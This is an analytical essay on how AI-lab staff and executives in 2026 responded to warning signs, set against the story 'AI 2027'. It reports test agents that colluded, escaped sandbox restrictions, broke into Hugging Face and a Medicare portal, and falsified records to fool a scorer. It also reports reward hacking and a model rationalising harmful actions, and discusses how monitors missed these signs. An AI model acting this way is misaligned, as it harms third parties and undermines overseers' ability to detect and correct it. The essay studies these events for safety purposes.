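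Staff took a bigger risk in another 2026 letter, in which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Because the signatories were opposing something their employers might have wanted to do, this letter is better evidence that some staff will resist their managers, though on a different subject.

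Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought "Pacing the Frontier" still played down the danger. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean present problems, such as models breaking out of their test environments, while many signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but defends it as necessary to get so many people to sign. The letter is therefore a poor measure of how frightened its signatories are.

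Seventy signatories left a comment, and akrolsmir's copy has them all. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, says trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but he has seen it pressure labs to "cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, has the impression that competition makes all the labs minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely but takes the chance of catastrophe seriously.

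Some of the signatories understand the problem that OpenBrain's safety team fails to solve. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google writes that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Anyone who believes this is unlikely to treat a clean test result as proof of safety. But people who do treat it as proof would have had less reason to sign, so the signatories may not be typical of lab staff.

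### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter while he worked at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

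Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Because he had just given up his stake in the company's value, it is hard to apply to him the suspicion some people have that talk of extinction is a way to make AI companies look powerful and valuable.

He also said that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he's right, these executives still see the danger but lack candour or the will to stop. That would make them rather like OpenBrain's CEO, who only feigns neutrality. But Coxon named nobody and described no particular conversation.

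Evan Hubinger, who currently leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. NDTV quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. He believes Anthropic is "trying its best" but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but worries about the risk from AI systems improving themselves. A safety lead who expected his employer to react badly would probably not have written this under his own name.

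Other people found Coxon's post too vague. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon gave no examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign, shared no emails, and named neither a project to shut down nor a manager who should resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, noted that he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public, and so wasn't really blowing the whistle on either company.

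These are fair complaints about his post as evidence of wrongdoing. An example of leaders overruling a specific warning would have been much better evidence of whether *AI 2027* is unfair to executives than the word "irresponsible" is. He may have had an innocent reason for leaving examples out, since a former employee who publishes internal emails could break confidentiality rules and be sued. Forlini also suggests that a post without details may make it easier for others to speak, because they won't feel that they have to prove everything. She says he proposed no legislation, but according to NDTV, he did suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable in his posts.

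An insider's alarm can also be mistaken. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Lab employees learn early what their company's models can do, but they know much less about what later models will do, and their colleagues may share the same exaggerated expectations.

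Reporters can also make a resignation seem more like an accusation than it was. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter saying the "world is in peril". Global News reports that he was worried about several connected crises, including bioterrorism, and that he was proud of his work and wanted to study poetry. But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That could be a serious criticism of Anthropic, or something an honest person might say about almost any workplace. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he hadn't expected so many people to share the letter.

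### Why others stay

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, later joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes the character and values of its model, Claude. In an essay about the move, he argues that working inside a frontier lab may be the most useful thing he can do for AI safety, though he says he is uncertain. He also stresses that the existential risk from AI is substantial and supports restraint in developing more capable systems.

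This argument doesn't require Anthropic to behave well overall. If the company will train Claude whether or not Carlsmith works there, a more careful person in his job could still reduce the risk. The argument works less well for somebody whose job is to make models more powerful, because doing that job well may bring the danger sooner.

Carlsmith accepts that money could affect his judgement. He says he'll try to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value, but adds, "I recognize some ongoing risk of distorting incentives, here." One reader asked why he would take equity at all, since he could lose a huge sum if his own work suggested that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith also showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself. Employees rarely admit these pressures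 so openly, though doing so doesn't remove them.

OpenAI employees give somewhat different reasons. In the statements Mowshowitz collected, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but that it "would be negligent" not to have a plan for one. His colleague Vie McCoy writes, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and wants AI to help eliminate death and disease. McCoy also thinks alignment needs continual investment and that recent events have shown it needs more than OpenAI had expected. On this view, stopping would also lead to deaths, so a person could accept some risk without being indifferent to it.

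At Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton leads a team that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Commenting on the letter, he says that "Oversight is a tractable problem", but that researchers need more time to make it robust. Dotiwalla says he dedicated his career to safety because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. Neither seems content with things as they are. They stay partly because they think the problem is solvable and that they can help solve it.

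A more ambitious defence is that a responsible lab should try to build very powerful AI first. Fortune (2026) describes the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so one's own company has the best chance of building it safely. But people at every lab can believe this. If staff at three rival companies all think theirs is the most responsible, at least two groups are wrong, and their mistake speeds up the race for everyone. One group may still be right, but we can't tell which from how sincere the staff are.

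Staff can also stay in order to object. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections from employees have worked surprisingly well, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies are afraid that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. This fear gives a researcher more influence before she resigns than after, but only if managers believe she might leave.

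Many worried people still work on making AI more capable. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the kind of work that Coxon gave up. Joseph signed the same letter and wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Geoff Penington of OpenAI says he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". So even if every researcher at a lab were frightened, we couldn't predict that any of them would stop.

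### Three dismissals and an anonymous revolt

No one is recorded arguing when OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning, but people at OpenAI argued about a similar possibility for months. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in the Hindustan Times, reports that some staff at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

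In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It suspected that information about its model designs had been leaked to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni and Korbak had used disappearing messages on the app Signal, which OpenAI hadn't approved. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to reporters. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that it should remain possible to monitor models' reasoning.

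Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. But even if OpenAI's is completely accurate, its effort to stop leaks removed people who argued for safety, much as OpenBrain's clearance rules did. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has a grievance and is reporting what others told him. Still, a justified dismissal can frighten people just as much as an unjustified one if they don't know exactly which rule was broken.

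Others besides the fired researchers were in dispute with their managers. On 2 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. By late November, the dispute had extended to whether to train new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. Their worries included models that cheat on tests to earn rewards or give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

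Some of these employees fear that executives will put profit before safety. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a wider tension between worried workers and managers who want to keep their company competitive. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow or withhold releases even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

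This is the closest the testimony comes to *AI 2027*'s picture of worried researchers and reluctant leaders. It doesn't fit perfectly, because staff disagree among themselves and executives such as Amodei have signed public warnings. The sources are also anonymous, so we can't tell how many work on safety or have seen their leaders overrule a specific warning.

### The people we haven't heard from

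If one in ten employees thought their company was reckless, and those employees were fifty times as likely as their colleagues to resign publicly, they would account for about 85% of public resignations. A reader who knew the company only from those resignations would think the great majority of its staff considered it reckless.

Other pressures discourage employees from criticizing their companies. Employees with equity lose money if criticism lowers the company's value, and confidentiality agreements may cover the examples that would make their criticism convincing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) followed six named whistleblowers, of whom one still works for the company in question and another won a legal case but can't find work. It also found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, and many more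 insiders may have decided not to speak at all.

Repetition can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. "The OpenAI Files", published in 2025, compiled legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports about OpenAI's leadership. Much of this material had already appeared in the media, according to Fortune (2025). A reader could therefore count one employee's account three times, in the original complaint, the news story and the compilation.

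Employees who are too easily reassured are particularly hard to identify from what they say. They don't realize they are too easily reassured, so they will honestly say that the precautions are adequate, just like colleagues who have good reasons to think so. To tell the two groups apart, we would have to know what evidence each person had seen. It is similarly hard to tell whether someone who blames competition really has no choice or has found a convenient excuse.

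Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier lab staff, which could at least show how common each attitude is. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, summarises the nearest substitute, a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 92 experts approached in labs, universities and civil society, 51 responded. Of these, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. The survey didn't measure whether respondents thought labs were doing these things, and only some respondents worked at a lab.

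AIWI and Coventry University designed a newer survey, with more useful questions, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The anonymous survey asks whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report. Since staff choose whether to take part and can skip any question, including the one about where they work, the results probably won't show what share of any company's staff is worried. They could still show what happens after somebody raises a concern, which the resignation letters mostly leave out.

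## What labs did when warning signs appeared

People who resign from AI companies rarely describe what happened after somebody noticed a specific problem. In 2026, companies published dated accounts of several such incidents because their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The accounts record who noticed a sign, whom they told and what they stopped. Nobody suspected these models of planning a takeover, so we can't infer from these cases how a lab would treat an Agent-4.

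### OpenAI's early signs

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which could take long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI kept them in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

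OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Cotra, who wrote the Magma story, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

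OpenAI had signs of trouble long before the attack. According to its technical report, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

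On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a software service they all shared. The next day, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls, reported a flaw to the software's developer and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. By then at least two groups at OpenAI had seen a message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know that it existed or what it meant.

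The on-call staff had an obvious innocent explanation in June, because a hacking test would be expected to set off an alarm about hacking. OpenBrain's leaders could similarly say that Agent-4 thinks about deception because it works on alignment. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we'd need to know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. The July decision is harder to defend, because by then the responders knew that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. They treated this as a software flaw and fixed it, but it was also evidence about the models, which hadn't changed.

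Hugging Face found the break-in without OpenAI's help. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's account of the incident. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point, it didn't know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

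On 19 July, another alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were breaking into more of its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after working it out, but took a long time to work it out. By The Decoder's count, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Counting from the internal team's sighting in late May, it took about eight weeks. OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more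 than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post for a wider audience, it wrote that they "should have". In the post, OpenAI also admitted to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. The difference in wording may be accidental, but the company had reason to choose its words carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

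Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers, can't settle how much OpenAI's staff were to blame. They spent six days at OpenAI and saw over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, almost all from 7 July or later. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the review. The researchers studied the agents' decisions closely, but the account of what staff saw in May and decided in June comes from OpenAI.

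METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

### Stopping and starting again

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Staff later found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

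A wider pause followed. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses by attacking them itself. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

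The attack on Hugging Face was only one reason for this. The company was also worried about Astra, an upcoming model that hadn't taken part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which it had concluded the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenBrain, in contrast, uses its models' growing abilities as a reason to tell the public less.

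Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. As with OpenBrain's Agent-3, Astra may be better behaved or just better at recognising traps. The traps caught GPT-5.6 Sol, but they might not catch a more capable model. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that could stop the model while it worked.

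OpenAI had to stop again just over three weeks after the largest run restarted. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI was now responding to warnings in days rather than weeks.

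OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That commits it to a condition, whereas the August pause is known mainly for its length. But OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, and in late November staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing about whether to train new models at all.

On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is good evidence that executives don't always dismiss unwelcome test results. But the evidence concerns only the public release. OpenBrain also withholds its most dangerous models from the public, and mistakenly continues to use them internally.

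The Medicare case reflects less well on OpenAI. In June, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It may have needed that time to establish what had happened, though it needed only about a day in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had already gone public and OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

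### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic started searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so the models hadn't needed to break out of the test environment. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access.

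The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't said whether anyone there, or at the company that built the tests, had noticed anything strange before 23 July. If nobody had, Anthropic's staff look better than OpenAI's in one respect, since they had no warning to dismiss, but that may be because the company wasn't looking for warnings.

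In August, while collecting records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed in September. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic's assessment of all four incidents describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the same four and no others as serious. When two searches find nearly the same cases, there are usually few left to find. However, both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both could have missed any kind of misbehaviour that the AI tends to overlook.

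Anthropic also withdrew its first interpretation of the incidents after running experiments on the transcripts. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of that incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

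Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company first called this "motivated reasoning" and later "biased reasoning". Its staff had also trusted the model too much. They wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when their only basis was what Claude had said. When Anthropic tested one of its newer automated monitors on the transcript, the monitor made the same mistake, accepting the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. OpenBrain's researchers also ask a suspect model to explain itself, but Anthropic corrected its error within about two months and published the correction.

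After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

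These pauses were narrower than the headlines might suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which had finished training in July, August–September and September–October. In the middle of this period, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic distinguishes between putting safety ahead of speed inside one company and a coordinated slowdown that others can verify, and it says the world needs the second as soon as possible, so his call wasn't necessarily hypocritical. But a rival who looked only at Anthropic's actions would have seen little reason to slow down.

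### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, used to commit it to pausing if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

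This is close to the argument that OpenBrain's leaders make about DeepCent in October 2027. The new condition would excuse almost any company in a close race from pausing, and the leading companies are usually close. One could defend the change by saying that a promise to lose the race would have been hard to keep, and that an honest policy is better than one the company would break under pressure. A lone pause might also let a less careful company take the lead. Still, the change makes *AI 2027* look less unfair to executives, because a real company adopted similar reasoning as policy well over a year before the date in the story.

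In the following months, Anthropic was more cautious than the new policy seemed to require. It paused parts of its training in the summer without waiting to establish a significant lead. OpenAI was pausing around the same time, so neither company gave the other much of an advantage. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain has to decide alone whether to pause.

### Google, and the dates side by side

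Google's case is the least documented one here. One of its models intruded into an outside system during a test in May, and the company confirmed this in September, after a press report. These dates don't show when its staff first knew. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told outsiders |
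|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, signs before the Hugging Face attack | May to early July | Some staff knew from late May | August |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | August | The government on 10 September |
| Anthropic, three breaches | From April | After it began searching on 23 July | 30 July |
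| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | September |
| Google, intrusion during a test | May | By September | September, after a press report |

Most of the delay came before the companies knew what had happened. Each disclosure made the next one more likely. Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI something to compare its evidence with, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing for METR's review turned up the fourth breach. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack or had kept quiet, several of these dates might be much later or missing.

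### Where the stories get labs wrong

Takeover stories portray labs too favorably in how they discover warning signs. In *AI 2027*, the alignment researchers look for evidence against Agent-4 and find it with experiments designed for the purpose. In 2026, the labs learned the most important facts from a victim, a service crash and a rival's press release.

The agents made little effort to hide. Those that attacked Hugging Face reasoned in readable English, and some wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. A few agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical. OpenAI had software that could read most of this evidence. The agents didn't need to think in ways that people can't follow, which is how Sable and Agent-4 defeat their developers.

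In an early hint of something worse, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff, but the staff and outside investigators had to rely on the same records. A more ambitious model could falsify records to hide evidence from people, and even a lab that read every transcript might miss it.

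The most interesting mismatch is in whether the warning reached the people making decisions. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders read the memo about Agent-4 before they decide. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in May doesn't seem to have told the people who needed to know in July. By OpenAI's account, no executive overruled a safety team about it, because the warning never reached an executive. This is less sinister than what happens in *AI 2027*, but also less competent. It gives some support to Ihor Kendiukhov, who wanted the stories to portray people as worse at their jobs.

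It also complicates the chain from evidence to belief to action. The evidence existed, and the people who had it may well have believed it, but they lacked either a reason to think it was their responsibility or a clear rule about whom to tell. More cautious executives at OpenAI might have changed little in June unless they had already set up a better way to hear bad news.

Some people did explain warnings away, though. Anthropic uses automated checks to flag training tasks that reward a model for cheating, and human reviewers then decide what to do. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in use too long. OpenBrain's optimists also complain that the probes give false positives. But Anthropic had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and a tired reviewer with a long queue can make this mistake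 without wanting to believe that the model is safe.

After the attack, OpenAI shifted the burden of proof for its most serious alarms. It now expects staff to pause whatever caused such an alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenBrain still puts the burden of proof on those who raise concerns. OpenAI's new rule would probably have required the on-call staff to stop the test in June, provided the alarm counted as serious enough. The rule's weakness is that somebody still has to decide which alarms are that serious.

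Compared with the record, the stories are harshest about whether labs will ever stop. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leaders don't pause for any warning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work within weeks. The responses also grew over the summer. OpenAI took no action on the test in June, interrupted it for about two days in July, paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and announced a much broader pause in September. So far, executives have cared enough about such warnings to delay their own products, although Max Harms expected almost nobody except alignment researchers to care.

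Even so, OpenAI's August response partly resembles the OpenBrain CEO's compromise, which adds safeguards but barely slows the work. OpenAI did stop at first, and it quarantined the model that had caused the trouble, but within about six weeks of the disclosure its largest run had resumed with more safety training and better monitoring. A milder response may have been proportionate, because the warning was milder than OpenBrain's. OpenAI's agents had attacked a company to cheat on a test, but they weren't plotting to control their successors.

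Real staff seem to understand better than OpenBrain's leaders do that a model can look safer than it is. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training, it modified the monitor to avoid teaching the model to evade monitoring. It has also been cautious about its newer models' better results in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know what they would do outside a simulation. OpenBrain's leaders would probably have reported the improvement without that caveat.

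### Decisions that nobody outside could see

A company that pauses after a public scandal may do so because it fears the scandal. By the time OpenAI identified its own agents, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Suppose pessimists expect 80% of labs to pause in such circumstances and optimists expect 90%. A pause then multiplies the odds in the optimists' favour by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the warning were secret, the figures might be the 10% and 50% imagined earlier, and one delay would multiply the odds by five. All of these figures are invented, but they illustrate why a lab's response to a secret warning is better evidence than its response to a public one.

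Anthropic made two such decisions before any of the incidents became public. In February, it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks.

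In April, Anthropic stopped making changes to its training tasks for about a month so that staff could check and rebuild them. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Staff had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their private reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach models to hide their thoughts. In a separate effort that began the same month, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

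No scandal forced Anthropic to do any of this, and OpenBrain does nothing comparable until the slowdown ending. Caution is still needed, for two reasons. We know about these decisions because Anthropic described them on 31 August, when it needed to persuade people that it was careful, and it had no similar reason to describe occasions when it carried on despite warning signs. A model that cheats is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choices.

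OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July, when no outsider was watching, support the opposite view. The company continued or restarted a test that it could have stopped with little loss. However, the people who made these decisions didn't understand what they were looking at, so the decisions are better evidence of how OpenAI passed on information than of what its leaders would have done if they had known. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is closer to a case of leaders acting on a clear internal warning, but it came after a summer of public incidents, when another one would have been very damaging.

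Some failures may never become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company that publishes such things is behaving better than OpenBrain, but it will look worse than a company that found the same gap and said nothing, or one that never checked.

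Outsiders have begun to see more of labs' internal information, though the terms vary by review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They worked only from the company's internal report. For a later project, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and examined internal data over about 11 weeks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to disclose that it had done so.

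The project found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Unlike a break-in, this warning sign has hurt nobody and benefits the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one.

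In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Cotra went further in a comment that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already passed the point it calls "dramatic acceleration".

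McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. This case tests the company's leaders better than the summer's pauses did, because the evidence is ambiguous, rivals are close behind, and slowing down would be expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that the sale was planned for later that month.

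## Experiments, exercises and accident studies on misread warnings

Anthropic's leaders have to judge ambiguous evidence about their own models while the company prepares to sell shares. They could misjudge it even if they are honest. Researchers can't easily experiment on these leaders, but have put students, accountants and engineers in milder versions of the same position.

### Knowing which side you are on

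In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their experiments on why negotiators fail to reach deals that would leave both sides better off. Pairs of students played the two sides of a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same testimony and had half an hour to settle, while legal costs reduced their payment. If they failed, a judge's decision determined what they got. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge would award and earned a bonus for a close guess. On average, the plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than the defendants, even though a biased guess could only cost a student money.

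In another version, the experimenters varied when the students learned which side they were on. When students knew before reading the testimony, their guesses differed by about $18,500, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they found out only after reading it, their guesses differed by about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. So the bias came mostly from how people read the evidence, and much less from wanting to win after reading it. This matters for labs because an employee nearly always knows which side she is on before she reads a warning.

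Students playing for a few dollars may not resemble professionals, but Babcock and Loewenstein also studied real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side had to name comparable districts and tended to choose ones that supported its position.

The bias also affected both sides. If lab executives read an ambiguous test result too generously, the labs' critics may read it too harshly, and we can't tell who is closer to the truth from how far apart they are.

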